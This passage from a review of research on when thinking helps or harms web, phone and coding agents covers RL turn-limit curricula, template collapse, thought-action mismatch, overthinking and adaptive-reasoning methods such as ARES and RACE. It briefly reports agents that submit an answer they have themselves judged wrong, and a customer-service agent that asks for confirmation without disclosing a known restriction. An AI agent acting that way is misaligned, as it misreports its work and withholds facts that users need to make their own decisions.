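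They then used the multiplicative schedule for much larger training runs, with 128,000 artificial tasks for WebVoyager and 11,000 for WebArena. A larger Gemma model judged which attempts had succeeded. The resulting success rates were:

| Training | WebVoyager (427 tasks) | WebArena (812 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.8% | 18.3% |
| Fixed limit of 10 turns | 59.1% | 23.8% |
| Fixed limit of 30 turns | 45.2% | 19.0% |
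| Curriculum from 10 to 30 turns | 64.8% | 26.1% |

The curriculum beat the untrained model by 2.7 standard errors on WebVoyager and 3.8 on WebArena. It also clearly beat training with a fixed limit of 30, which left the agent worse than the untrained model on WebVoyager. Its lead over the fixed limit of 10 is less certain, at 1.7 standard errors on WebVoyager and about one on WebArena. Most of the WebArena gain came from practice with short attempts, and lengthening them added little or nothing.

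In WebGym, Bai and colleagues got better results by shortening attempts. When they lowered the limits for easy, medium and hard tasks from 15, 30 and 45 turns to 10, 20 and 30, the best success rate during training rose from 38.2% to 42.9%. This is compatible with Shen and colleagues' finding, although it seems to point the other way. Neither team did best with the longest attempts it tried, and the new WebGym limits cover the same range as Shen and colleagues' curriculum, which set the limit by stage of training rather than by task difficulty.

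### How thoughts change during RL

As Shen and colleagues' agent learned to take more turns, it went back to earlier pages and started new searches more often, while its number of tokens per step fell below the starting level. Its thoughts also ended up much shorter than those of the agent trained with a fixed limit of 10 turns. Training did not reward brevity, so extra turns seem to have helped more than extra reasoning.

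An agent's thoughts can get shorter simply because it has practiced. In *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* (2025), an agent learning to play games wrote shorter thoughts as it got used to a level and longer ones when it reached a harder level. The report mentions a similar decline in length on other tasks with graphical interfaces.

Short reasoning may make an agent worse at checking its work. In one run, Shen and colleagues' agent needed a GitHub repository from 2022. It noted that the one it had found was from 2021 and didn't meet the criteria, but submitted it anyway. Shen and colleagues suggest that longer reasoning could prevent such mistakes, though here the agent had already written the correct conclusion and failed to act on it.

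Thoughts can also get longer during RL. In *OpenWebRL* (2026), an agent that works from screenshots of web pages wrote longer replies as training went on. To find out why, the researchers searched the replies for phrases that indicate four habits: summarising the history, planning another try, diagnosing an obstacle such as a CAPTCHA, and checking the answer against each requirement. Replies with these phrases grew more than replies without them. All four habits were present early in training, so the agent was doing more of what it already did rather than learning new ways to reason. Some of the extra text, such as checking requirements, could prevent errors, but a long diagnosis of a CAPTCHA may only record that the agent is stuck.

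Length therefore says little about whether the thoughts are any good. Another danger is that they become generic. An agent might write "I should find the relevant section and open it" on every page, which is never wrong and never helps it choose a link. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, call this "template collapse". If X is the prompt and Z is the thought, the total variety of an agent's thoughts splits into two parts:

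H(Z) = I(X; Z) + H(Z | X)

The mutual information I(X; Z) measures how much the thought Z depends on the prompt X. The conditional entropy H(Z | X) measures how much the thoughts vary when the prompt stays the same. An agent can have high conditional entropy just by rewording the same generic advice, so researchers who track only entropy would miss that its thoughts barely depend on the prompt.

Their test for collapse finds which prompt in a batch makes a given thought most likely under the model. If the thoughts are specific, this is usually the prompt that produced them. With generic thoughts, the test does no better than guessing, which would be right 1.56% of the time with 64 prompts. By this standard, a thought that names the Bestsellers link is specific even if it is only one line long.

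Wang, Gui and colleagues trace collapse to the same problem that holds back a weak agent in GRPO. When all the attempts at a task get similar rewards, the part of the training signal that depends on success nearly disappears, but the penalties that keep the model stable and its text varied remain just as strong. Those penalties don't depend on what is in the prompt, so over time their updates can make the model's thoughts about different situations more alike.

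To prevent this, they trained only on the tasks where rewards varied most between attempts. With Qwen2.5-3B, this raised the best success rate on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, from 12.9% to 28.9%. The average gain over four puzzle and mathematics tasks was 6.9 points. To check that variation in the rewards was the cause, they also trained four agents on tasks whose rewards varied by different amounts. The less the rewards varied, the worse the agent performed and the more generic its thoughts became.

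The researchers also found that thoughts became shorter in all eight training runs, none of which involved websites, and they describe this as a sign of collapse. But one of those runs used their own remedy, which is supposed to keep thoughts specific. A web agent whose thoughts shrink during RL may be collapsing into templates, or it may just be becoming more concise. The prompt-matching test could distinguish between the two.

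## When does thinking make an agent worse?

Generic thoughts waste tokens, but thinking can also turn a right action into a wrong one. In the LaRMA shop, three of four models bought the right product more often without writing thoughts. Some agents trained on WebCoT's plans acted on prices and buttons that didn't exist. Researchers have traced losses like these to several causes, but most of their evidence comes from phone apps, coding, search tools and simulated customer service, and little comes from web browsing.

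### Unstable choices on phone apps

A phone agent works much like a web agent. It sees a screen, usually as a screenshot, and taps, scrolls or types. *Scaling, Benchmarking, and Reasoning of Vision-Language Agents for Mobile GUI Navigation* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduced HyperTrack, a collection of about 16,000 tasks that people recorded in 674 Chinese apps, and tested agents on it and on four older datasets. As in Mind2Web, the agent sees one recorded screen at a time and has to reproduce the person's next action.

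Averaged over the five datasets, Qwen3-VL-8B Instruct matched 60.4% of the recorded actions and the Thinking version matched 55.0%. The 4B versions scored 59.4% and 54.5%. (On working websites the Thinking version of Qwen3-VL did better than Instruct, most clearly in the WorkArena L1 tests by Enomoto and colleagues.)

The Instruct and Thinking versions have different weights, but Qu and colleagues also tested two versions of MiMo-VL and two of GUI-Owl, which can run with or without thinking on the same weights. They scored each of these four models on six sets of steps, counting one dataset twice because it has both detailed and general instructions. Thinking lowered the share of exact matches in 21 of the 24 comparisons, by as much as 13.8 percentage points.

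To find out why, the researchers took 3,438 steps and sampled the model's answer to each one 512 times per setting. They measured stability (θ), the share of samples with the right action, and diversity, the entropy of the choices, which rises as the samples spread over more actions. Thinking made the choices more diverse. It mostly raised stability on steps where the model had been inconsistent without thinking and lowered it on steps where the model had already been reliable, and the losses outweighed the gains.

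Most of the extra variety in the model's actions comes from its thoughts. Given the same thought each time, the model nearly always chose the same action. A model that taps the right button every time without thinking may, when it does think, write a different thought on each try, and some of those thoughts lead it to a different action.

With eight tries per step, the thinking model came out ahead. This measure, pass@8, counts a step as solved if at least one of eight samples is right:

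pass@k = 1 − (1 − θ)ᵏ

Here is an invented example with two steps, A and B:

| | θ on step A | θ on step B | Average with one try | Average pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without thinking | 1.00 | 0.00 | 50% | 50% |
| With thinking | 0.80 | 0.15 | 47.5% | 86% |

Thinking makes the model slightly less likely to give the right command on the first try but much more likely to give it at least once in eight tries, because a small chance of success on each try adds up. A web agent can't easily use this advantage because it carries out one command per turn, so it would need a way to recognise the right command among the eight. Voting wouldn't find it on step B, where most of the samples are wrong.

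Part of the pattern is unavoidable, because accuracy can only fall on steps the model always gets right and only rise on steps it always gets wrong. Any two models with somewhat different strengths would show the same pattern if researchers sorted the steps by one model's results. The experiment shows that thinking makes choices less consistent, but it is weaker evidence that an agent should think whenever it is unsure.

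### Does the grading create the loss?

Like Mind2Web, these datasets count only the recorded action as correct, even if another would have worked. An agent whose choices vary more will probably lose credit more often for choosing valid alternatives.

Zhang, Gao and Xu (2026), in *Does Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Help Mobile GUI Agents?*, looked for this problem directly. They compared six pairs of models with and without thinking. On AndroidControl, one of the recorded datasets, they found 67 cases that Claude 3.7 Sonnet got right without thinking and wrong with it. They read all 67 and sorted them by cause:

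| Cause of the failure | Cases |
|---|---|
| Valid action that the grader rejected | 32 |
| The recording shows only one screen, so the agent couldn't check earlier ones | 10 |
| Unclear instruction | 8 |
| Claude misread the screen | 7 |
| Claude reasoned correctly but gave a different answer | 6 |
| Other mistakes by Claude | 4 |

Three-quarters of the apparent harm therefore came from the benchmark. But the researchers didn't review the roughly 113 cases that Claude got right only with thinking, or those it failed both with and without thinking. An agent that doesn't think also loses credit for valid alternatives. The review shows that the grading is noisy, but not how much it favours agents that don't think.

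In an ordinary recorded test, the agent's history contains the person's actions and none of the agent's own thoughts, which could put a thinking model at a disadvantage. Qu and colleagues also ran a "semi-online" test, in which the software adds the agent's own action and thought to the history whenever the action matches the recording. Both Qwen3-VL-8B models improved, to 62.8% for Instruct and 57.4% for Thinking, but the gap stayed at about 5.4 points. Between the 4B models it widened from 4.9 to 8.2 points, so missing thoughts don't explain why the Thinking models score lower.

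The semi-online test still accepts only one action per step, so it still marks valid alternatives as wrong. Its scores tracked success on AndroidWorld, an interactive test, more closely than the ordinary scores did. But that comparison covered only six models, and a test can rank models well overall while still scoring thinking agents a few points too low.

Results from AndroidWorld itself are more useful here. It has 116 tasks on a simulated phone and checks the state of the apps at the end, so any route can succeed. Zhang, Gao and Xu ran five pairs of models with two agent programs, M3A and T3A. With thinking, the success rates changed by these amounts, in percentage points:

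| Model | M3A, screenshot with numbered elements | M3A, accessibility tree | T3A, accessibility tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | +9.5 | +5.2 | +4.3 |
| GLM-4.5V | +3.5 | +2.6 | +7.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −2.5 | −2.7 | −3.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | −5.2 | −6.9 | −1.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | −22.4 | −12.0 | −8.6 |

The standard error of each change is about 6 points if we treat the runs as independent samples, so most of these results are compatible with no effect. Claude's gain with numbered screenshots is much more convincing when we compare the runs task by task. With thinking, Claude solved 12 tasks it had failed without thinking and failed only one it had solved, which would be very unlikely if thinking made no difference.

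Grading can't explain why Qwen3-VL-4B lost 26 tasks in the same set-up. The researchers noticed this model often repeated itself while reasoning. Because Alibaba had reported better results for its Thinking versions, the researchers suspect the prompts or output format also mattered. The 8B model did worse in all three set-ups, as it did on recorded steps, but each drop is about one standard error or less.

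Zhang, Gao and Xu also stress that models with and without thinking fail on different tasks. On AndroidWorld with numbered screenshots, the thinking version of Gemini failed 14 tasks that the non-thinking version completed, and completed 12 that it failed. They conclude that thinking's real benefits and harms cancel out. Some of those changes must be luck, as with the tasks lost at higher effort settings, and the paper doesn't report a repeated run for comparison.

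### When the thought and the action disagree

An agent can also identify the right action in its reasoning and then take a different one. Qu and colleagues looked for this in 10,000 steps by GUI-Owl-7B. Three other models read each thought, along with the screen, and predicted which action it implied. Each model made 32 predictions, and the researchers used the majority prediction. This method matched human labels on 90% of 648 test cases.

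GUI-Owl-7B's actions matched the recording 73.7% of the time when they agreed with its thoughts, and 18.3% of the time when they didn't. Thought and action disagreed on about a quarter of all steps. If those steps had matched the recording as often as the others, the model's overall score would have risen from about 60% to 74%.

That is probably an upper limit on the gain. A confusing screen can cause both a mismatch and a wrong action, so removing the mismatch wouldn't necessarily fix the action. The measurement also depends on how much the judging models can infer without the thought. If a thought says only "continue with the task", a judge that sees the screen may still predict the right tap, and the thought is then scored as if it had specified that tap.

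Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Say One Thing, Do Another?*, asked whether the thought or the action is usually the wrong one. Let c be the thought, f(c) the action that it implies, a the action the agent takes and a* the recorded action. They define two kinds of mismatch:

- Execution gap: the share of steps where f(c) = a* but a ≠ a*. The thought is right and the action is wrong.
- Reasoning gap: the share of steps where f(c) ≠ a* but a = a*. The thought is wrong and the action is right.

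In tests of six phone agents on three datasets, the execution gap was the larger of the two gaps in 14 of the 18 agent-dataset combinations. Both gaps shrank as the UI-TARS agents grew from 2 to 72 billion parameters, but the execution gap stayed above 10% even in the largest. These agents often seem to know what to do but fail to turn it into a correct command.

One difficult part of that conversion is giving a position on the screen. ScreenSpot tests this by asking a model to locate the element that matches an instruction. In tests by Zhang, Gao and Xu, Gemini 2.0 Flash drew a correct box around the element 50.2% of the time without thinking and 21.5% with it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell from 27.5% to 11.4%. But when Claude had to give the centre of the element instead of a box, thinking raised its score from 6.4% to 15.0%.

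Nearly all the new errors on ScreenSpot were wrong coordinates. These errors almost disappeared on AndroidControl, where the prompt listed each element's position. A web agent that chooses a numbered element from an accessibility tree should also avoid most of them.

Qu and colleagues examined 108 cases in which GUI-Owl-7B's action didn't match its reasoning. In 66 of them, the model chose the wrong type of action, such as scrolling after a thought about tapping. In another 40, it chose the right type but the wrong target. In Mouseli and Moayedi's earlier lock experiment, actions followed the reasoning closely, but the agents only had to name a file in a short text command.

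### Familiar tasks

Thinking may do more harm on tasks that an agent has practised, because it has already learned what to do. The main evidence comes from tests of ByteDance's agent UI-TARS, some of them on web pages. In *UI-TARS*, Qin, Ye and colleagues (2025) trained the 7-billion-parameter version to act both with and without thoughts, then used the prompt to choose between the two.

The agent was first tested on Mind2Web's recorded web pages and two phone datasets, AndroidControl and GUI Odyssey. Its training included data for all three. With one sample per step, it did slightly worse on every dataset when it used thoughts. With 16 or 64 samples, it did clearly better with thoughts, much like the pass@8 result on HyperTrack.

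On AndroidWorld, however, for which UI-TARS had no training data, both the 7B and 72B versions did much better with thoughts in the single-sample comparison. Qin and colleagues published these comparisons as a chart without exact figures, so it is hard to tell how certain the small losses on the familiar datasets are.

One proposed explanation is that each thought is another chance to make a mistake, such as referring to an object that isn't on the screen. Thinking helps little on familiar tasks, but the agent needs it on unfamiliar ones to apply what it knows.

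Some results from Dong and colleagues fit this explanation. On a phone dataset called AiTZ, the agents UI-TARS and AgentCPM-GUI took the right action after a wrong thought more often than they took the wrong action after a right thought. Dong and colleagues think these agents had learned shortcuts from screen to action during training and were not using their own reasoning, in which case the thoughts only made the output longer.

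But the UI-TARS tests also differ in how they are scored. The three familiar datasets are recordings that count only one action per step as correct, while AndroidWorld is interactive and gives credit for any route that completes the task. Thoughts could look better on AndroidWorld just because it doesn't penalise valid alternatives.

In the HyperTrack study, thinking lowered scores on a new dataset of recorded tasks by 1.5 to 5.8 points for all four models that could run with or without it. On CAGUI, a set of recorded tasks in Chinese apps, thinking raised the scores of three of the same four models by 0.8 to 6.4 points. Neither familiarity with the tasks nor the grading method predicts both results. A better test would compare an agent with and without thoughts on one interactive benchmark, before and after it practises similar tasks.

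Long thoughts give an agent more chances to make a mistake than short ones, so their length might matter too. Zhang, Gao and Xu gave GLM-4.6V different thinking budgets on AndroidControl, using instructions that spelled out each step:

| Thinking budget, in tokens | Correct actions |
|---|---|
| 0 | 70.32% |
| 128 | 71.55% |
| 256 | 71.00% |
| 512 | 70.38% |
| 1,024 | 70.33% |
| No limit | 70.41% |

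The model did best with the smallest thinking budget above zero, which supports methods that limit thinking, but scores across all budgets differed by only 1.2 points. With unlimited thinking, the model lost the small gain but did no worse than it did without thinking. The clearer drawback was that Claude 3.7 Sonnet generated 3 to 15 times as many output tokens when it thought, across all the phone tests.

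### Thinking in place of looking

An agent that imagines the result of an action may not bother to check it. Cuadron, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Danger of Overthinking*, studied this in coding agents that fix bugs from SWE-bench Verified. They define overthinking as relying on internal reasoning instead of feedback from the environment, and describe three forms of it:

- Analysis paralysis. The agent writes longer and longer plans and makes little progress.
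- Rogue actions. It issues several dependent commands at once, without waiting to see whether the first one worked.
- Premature disengagement. It stops because it predicts that the task is finished or hopeless, and doesn't check.

All three could happen in a browser. In the best-sellers task, a rogue agent would click Reports and then name a button on the next page before seeing that page.

The researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet read about 4,000 attempts by 19 models to fix bugs and score each one from 0 to 10 for overthinking, without telling it whether the fix had worked. Reasoning models averaged 3.5 and general-purpose models 2.2. Models with higher scores fixed fewer bugs, with each extra point associated with a success rate about 8 percentage points lower among reasoning models and about 16 lower among general-purpose models.

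These correlations don't show that too much thinking caused the failures. An agent stuck on a hard bug often writes long plans or gives up early, so failure can cause the behaviour the judge calls overthinking. Weaker models may also overthink and fail more often.

One result partly addresses this problem because it compares attempts at the same bug. OpenAI's o1 fixed 21.0% of the bugs at low effort. Making two attempts per bug and keeping the one with the lower overthinking score raised the rate to 27.3%, a gain of about 2.3 standard errors. The score therefore helps predict which attempt will work. However, a judge that reads a whole run can often detect that it is going badly, whatever the cause, so the result doesn't establish that overthinking causes the failures.

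"Overthinking" in this study means ignoring the environment, which a model can do with short thoughts or long ones. At high reasoning effort, o1 fixed 29.1% of the bugs and overthought slightly less than at low effort, with an average overthinking score of 2.43 compared with 2.77.

The format for calling tools mattered more than the effort setting. When o1 at high effort could use its built-in format, its success rate rose from 29.1% to 47.7% and its overthinking score fell to 1.05. Some of the rogue actions may therefore have been formatting problems.

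Search agents provide clearer examples of a model thinking instead of checking. In *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?*, Żywot, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a system in which one copy of Qwen3-8B plans the work and sends tasks to helpers that search the web, run code or read files. They found questions that the system answered correctly without thinking but wrongly when the planner could think first. In one, the planner decided that an online document was inaccessible and gave up without searching for it. In another, it had a strong guess about part of the question and wrote a search query to confirm it. Without thinking, it used a neutral query and found the answer on its first search. In a third, it did a calculation in its thoughts instead of running code, and got it wrong.

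In each case, the thought replaced a source of information that the planner needed, which is the limit that Li and Shi's equations describe.

Such failures were exceptions in this system. On GAIA's 165 questions, letting the planner think raised accuracy from 12.7% to 23.0%, or about 17 more right answers. It also cut the average number of tool calls per question across five benchmarks from 2.7 to 1.1. Some of the skipped calls would have been useless. For one question about a line of dialogue in a video, the planner without thinking called a nonexistent video tool 15 times. With thinking, it noticed that it had no such tool and found the line with one web search. Making few searches is therefore a poor sign of overthinking unless the answers also get worse.

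### Saying less to the user

Agents that talk to a user have another way to fail, because reasoning that stays hidden can't inform the user. Li, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Makes LLM Agents Introverted*, tested this in simulated customer service for a shop and an airline. The agents answered a simulated customer and used software tools to change orders or bookings. In one version, the agent had to call a "think" function before every reply or tool call. The success rates without and with this rule, in percent, were:

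| Model | Retail (115 tasks) | Airline (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 75.2 → 73.2 | 50.0 → 42.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 69.0 → 68.1 | 58.0 → 52.0 |
| GPT-4o | 64.0 → 57.9 | 44.0 → 42.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.8 → 37.4 | 58.0 → 20.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 73.0 → 66.4 | 54.2 → 58.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 60.0 → 53.9 | 34.0 → 18.0 |

Scores fell in 11 of the 12 comparisons. Only Gemini's two losses, each more than four standard errors, are clearly too large to be chance on their own. The other models' losses average about 5 points and are hard to dismiss because they are consistent. On a third test, with a phone assistant, the scores of four of the six models changed by less than one point.

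GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and gpt-oss-120b are reasoning models that already think before they answer. The rule made them think a second time, so the comparison is between one round of thinking and two. An extra call before every action could also disrupt how a model uses its tools. That might explain Gemini's collapse, but the researchers didn't test it.

The paper's explanation is that thinking makes agents tell users less. It splits each reply into single statements and counts those that give the user information, such as a rule or a list of options. With thinking, the count fell for nearly every model. Replies of at least 150 tokens also became rarer, falling from 1.24 to 0.40 per task for DeepSeek-V3.1 and from 0.64 to 0.12 for GPT-4o.

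One retail task shows how thinking first can cause a failure. A customer wanted to return several items and cancel a garden hose from a recent order, but only if the shop could cancel the hose alone. The agent without the think function warned that it could cancel only the whole order, and the customer decided to keep the order. The agent that had to think before acting planned the cancellation and asked the customer to confirm without mentioning the restriction. The customer agreed, and the task failed.

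However, reduced disclosure doesn't explain the largest losses. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost far more than any other model, yet it wrote nearly as many long replies per task (0.34, down from 0.42). GPT-5 lost 8 points on the airline tasks while writing about three long replies per task in both versions. The models that became much terser, such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1, had smaller or mixed losses.

Li and colleagues also prompted agents to share relevant information with the user. This raised five of six scores by 1.7 to 4 points, or one to three tasks each, and left the sixth unchanged. The result suggests that telling users more may help in general. It doesn't show that the prompt reverses the harm from compulsory thinking, because the agents in this test had no think function.

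M2's large gain on Tau² from keeping its earlier thoughts suggests that hidden thoughts can also help in customer service. The results may differ because MiniMax trained M2 to keep its earlier thoughts, while Li and colleagues imposed a rule on models that may never have been trained to follow it.

An agent that shops for a real person may discover that an item is out of stock or that a fare is non-refundable. If it mentions that fact only in its hidden reasoning, the person may approve a purchase they would have refused. The main web benchmarks wouldn't detect this kind of harm, because WebArena, WorkArena L1, WebShop and Online-Mind2Web give the agent a complete instruction at the start and no user to consult.

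## Can an agent learn when to think?

An agent that thinks before every action uses extra compute at every step, even though many of its thoughts change nothing. In the best-sellers task, choosing Reports takes some judgment, but typing the last day of January into a date field takes almost none. Ideally, an agent would think only at the few steps that decide the outcome and act immediately at the others.

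An agent that thinks only when necessary could save many tokens and a lot of time. In *ARES*, Yang, Hou and colleagues (2026) ran OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b on WebArena and counted an average of 58 reasoning tokens per step at low effort and 2,154 at high effort. Thinking adds time because a model generates tokens one after another. In *Why Generate a Click?*, Gan, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested a small agent that needed 0.24 seconds per step without thoughts and 1.65 seconds with them.

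*Agent-Omit* (Ning, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested which thoughts an agent can do without by running Qwen3-8B on 200 WebShop requests. Thoughts made up 45.1% of the tokens, actions only 2.7%, and page text the rest. For each of the 12 turns, the researchers deleted that turn's thought and let the agent finish the task. Deleting a thought from the middle of a run often saved tokens without lowering success, but deleting one from the beginning or the end did harm. The researchers suggest that the first thought contains the plan, and that an agent missing a late thought has to write more to recover the context. However, Qwen3-8B normally bought the right product only about 7% of the time, so the test could easily have missed a small drop in success.

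### Choosing an effort level for each step

ARES adds a second model, called a router, to the agent. Before each step, the router reads the task, the history and the current page, and sets the main model's effort to low, medium or high. In the experiments, the main model was gpt-oss-20b and the router was the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B.

No dataset lists how much effort each step of a web task needs, so Yang, Hou and colleagues produced their own labels:

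1. They start with successful runs. For WebArena, they used runs published by the AgentOccam team.
2. At each step of a run, the main model tries to choose the next action three times at each effort level.
3. The label is the lowest level that reproduces the recorded action in all three tries. If low effort clicks Reports twice out of three times and medium effort does so every time, the label is "medium".
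4. GPT-5 writes a few sentences justifying each label, and the router learns to write the justification followed by the label.

The results on WebArena were:

| How the agent sets its effort | Success rate | Reasoning tokens per task |
|---|---|---|
| Always low | 37.4% | 520 |
| Always medium | 42.6% | 4,170 |
| Always high | 45.0% | 21,424 |
| At random for each step | 40.3% | 6,643 |
| GPT-5 chooses, without training | 41.1% | 8,990 |
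| ARES router | 46.5% | 11,723 |

The router scored 1.5 percentage points higher than an agent that always used high effort, with 45.3% fewer reasoning tokens. Judging by the token counts, the test set had 129 tasks, so the lead is only two tasks. Its standard error is about 6 points, so it is indistinguishable from zero, and the router could even be several points worse. Yang, Hou and colleagues suggest that constant high effort can make an agent lose focus or format its actions wrongly, but a difference of two tasks is no evidence of that.

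The experiment also doesn't show that the router picks the right steps. The router solved eight more tasks than random choice, a difference of about one standard error, but used 76% more reasoning tokens. A fairer comparison would give random choice the same number of tokens. Constant medium effort solved five fewer tasks than the router and used about a third of the router's tokens.

Effort made a much clearer difference on BrowseComp-Plus, a version of BrowseComp in which agents search a fixed collection of documents. The success rate was 8.0% at low effort and 42.7% at high effort. The router reached 41.3% with 41.8% fewer reasoning tokens than constant high effort. Random choice reached 30.7%, nearly two standard errors below the router, but used well under half as many tokens as the router.

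These percentages cover only reasoning tokens, so they overstate the saving on a whole task. On WebArena, the router saved about 9,700 tokens per task, which is roughly a tenth of the agent's total if it read as much page text as the agent Lee and colleagues tested on WebArena-Lite. The share of money and time saved would be larger, because the model generates these tokens, and generating a token costs more and takes longer than reading one.

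On WebArena, the router mostly chose low effort for the first three steps, which often just open a forum or another section of a site. It chose high effort more often later, when the history was longer. It used high effort most often for going back to an earlier page and for "branch", AgentOccam's command for changing the plan. Yang, Hou and colleagues conclude that correcting mistakes takes more thought.

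That is plausible, but the labels could also produce this pattern because, like Mind2Web's scores, they count only the recorded action as correct. An agent on the wrong page can often recover in several ways. If the model chooses a different good action at low effort, it is marked wrong, and the step seems to need more thought than it does.

Labelling steps separately also ignores how one choice of effort affects the next. Yang, Hou and colleagues therefore trained the router further with GRPO on customer-service tasks, using a reward for success minus a penalty for effort. On the retail tasks, success rose from 54.8% to 58.5%, or about four more tasks, and reasoning tokens fell by 27%. They report no such training for WebArena.

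### Removing thoughts that later actions don't need

A thought can be useful long after the agent writes it. If an agent's first thought lists everything a shopper wants, the next few clicks may need no further thinking. RACE, a method Cheng and colleagues published in October 2026, looks for thoughts an agent can skip because earlier ones already support its actions.

RACE measures how likely the model is to write a known action a, given the prompt h. For an action with M tokens, the average log-likelihood is

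ℓ(a | h) = (1/M) Σₘ log π(aₘ | h, a₁, …, aₘ₋₁)

A value of 0 means that the model is certain to write the action, and lower values mean that it is less likely to. The procedure takes a successful run and works through it in order:

1. Calculate ℓ for every action with all the thoughts in place.
2. Keep the first thought. Then delete the second one and recalculate ℓ for that turn's action and all later actions, leaving everything else in the run unchanged.
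3. If no action's ℓ falls by more than 0.001, leave the thought out. Otherwise, put it back.
4. Repeat this for each later thought, with the earlier deletions still in effect.

Here is an example with invented numbers. An agent searches for a shirt, opens a product and chooses a colour:

| Thoughts in the run | ℓ, search | ℓ, open product | ℓ, choose colour | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | −0.0200 | −0.0050 | −0.0100 | Starting point |
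| 1 and 3 | −0.0200 | −0.0056 | −0.0103 | Falls of 0.0006 and 0.0003, so delete thought 2 |
| 1 only | −0.0200 | −0.0056 | −0.2500 | Fall of 0.2397, so keep thought 3 |

Without thought 3, the model's average probability for each token of the colour choice drops from about 99% to 78%. The shortened run therefore keeps thoughts 1 and 3. The procedure would also have kept thought 2 if deleting it had reduced ℓ for the colour choice by 0.002, even though thought 2's own turn didn't need it.

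To check that a fall in likelihood predicts a changed action, Cheng and colleagues also deleted all the thoughts after a certain turn and had the model choose each later action four times. Actions whose likelihood had barely fallen usually stayed the same, and those whose likelihood had fallen further changed more often. Calculating the likelihood of an existing action takes much less computation than generating new ones, so they could repeat the procedure throughout training.

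In the first stage of training, Qwen3.5-9B learns to imitate shortened versions of successful runs by a stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. In the second, the researchers train it with GRPO and apply the same deletion test to its own successful runs. The training doesn't reinforce thoughts that fail the test, and a small extra loss term encourages the agent to act immediately on those turns.

On the 500 test requests in WebShop, the agent trained with RACE succeeded 53.4% of the time and wrote an average of 535 reasoning tokens per run. An agent with the same two stages of training but no deletions succeeded 52.0% of the time and wrote an average of 2,702. The 1.4-point difference in success is less than half a standard error, and a true loss of more than about 5 points is unlikely. The important result is therefore the 80.2% cut in reasoning tokens. RACE also cut reasoning tokens by 32% to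 62% on three benchmarks outside the browser, with success rates 0.2 to 1.3 points lower than after standard training.

The agent skipped thoughts on only 7% of WebShop turns after the imitation stage, but on 56% after reinforcement learning. Those skips alone can't explain an 80% saving, so either the remaining thoughts were shorter or the runs had fewer turns.

One run shows which steps the agent learned to take without writing out its reasoning. A shopper wanted a 60-piece tray of individually wrapped chocolates for less than $60. The agent wrote a thought about what to search for, then opened a product and read its description without writing another. The description didn't include whether the chocolates were individually wrapped. The agent noted this in one line and opened the features page, which confirmed that they were. It then went back and bought them without writing any more reasoning.

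Removing almost all thoughts seems to lower the success rate. In one variant, Cheng and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to unnecessary thoughts as they did to any other text, but kept the term that encourages immediate action. The agent's reasoning fell to 124 tokens per run and its success rate fell to 46.0%, more than two standard errors below the full method. The variant changes the training as well as the amount of thinking, so the missing thoughts may not account for the whole drop in success.

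### A reward for skipping thoughts

AdaptThink uses a simpler approach, which Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptThink*, developed for mathematics problems. The model gets a reward for a right answer and a small bonus, δ, for answering without a thought. Training then favours skipping the thought on a problem if

accuracy without thinking + δ > accuracy with thinking

At first, a reasoning model almost never answers without thinking, so the researchers force half of its training answers to begin without any thinking. This training shortened a 1.5-billion-parameter model's responses by 53% on average and raised its accuracy by 2.4 points on three sets of math problems.

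Cheng and colleagues adapted AdaptThink for agents to compare it with RACE. For each successful run, the agent earned a bonus of 0.05 times the share of turns without a thought. On WebShop, the AdaptThink agent succeeded in 44.6% of runs and used 748 reasoning tokens per run. RACE's success rate was 8.8 points higher, a difference of 2.8 standard errors. On AppWorld, where agents use apps through code, AdaptThink scored 3.6 points higher than RACE, a difference of only about 1.3 standard errors.

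A weakness of the bonus is that it is the same for every turn, so skipping a thought before a routine click earns as much as skipping one before a difficult choice. If the difficult choice goes wrong, the whole run loses its reward, but the reward does not show that the missing thought was the cause.

*Think Fast and Slow* (Yang, Ye et al., 2026) introduces CogRouter, which lets an agent choose among four depths of reasoning, from none to comparing the consequences of several actions, and gives credit to individual steps. At each step of a successful run, the model writes a thought at every depth for the same action, and the depth that makes the action most likely gets the most credit. CogRouter was tested with Qwen2.5-7B in ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, two text games that don't involve web pages. It succeeded 82.3% of the time on average, compared with 68.3% after ordinary GRPO, and used 62%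 fewer tokens. On ALFWorld, the GRPO agent chose the deepest level at 76.8% of steps and the CogRouter agent at 12.3%.

### An optional tool for thinking

A developer can also let the model decide when to think without training it to do so. In 2025, Anthropic described a "think" tool that Claude can call in the middle of a task to write down a thought. Calling the tool has no effect on the outside world. In simulated customer service for an airline, adding the tool and a prompt with examples of good reasoning raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's success rate from 37.0% to 57.0%. On retail tasks, the tool alone raised it from 78.3% to 81.2%.

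The airline result doesn't show how much the choice of when to think mattered, because the examples also taught Claude how to apply the airline's rules. Without the examples, Claude did about as well with the tool as with its built-in extended thinking, which happens before each response. Anthropic later added a note recommending extended thinking over the tool in most cases.

The tool didn't help a smaller model in a web shop. When Cheng and colleagues gave it to an untrained Qwen3.5-9B, the model bought the right product 14.0% of the time and used 2,154 reasoning tokens per run, compared with 15.6% and 2,713 tokens for the ordinary agent. The difference in success could easily be chance, but the token saving is small next to what RACE and AdaptThink achieved. A prompt that allowed the model to skip thoughts saved even less. It seems that this model had to learn when to think.

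### Choosing a click without generating text

Some steps may not need any generated text, not even a command. A language model processes its whole prompt before it writes the first token, and its internal activations at that point may already indicate its next action. In October 2026, Gan, Liang and colleagues added small classifiers, called decision heads, that read the next action from these activations.

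The agent sees a screenshot with numbered boxes around the elements. One head predicts the type of action, another picks a box, and a third picks any text to enter from a list or leaves the writing to the model. Multiplying their probabilities gives the confidence in the action:

c = p(type) · p(box | type) · p(text | type, box)

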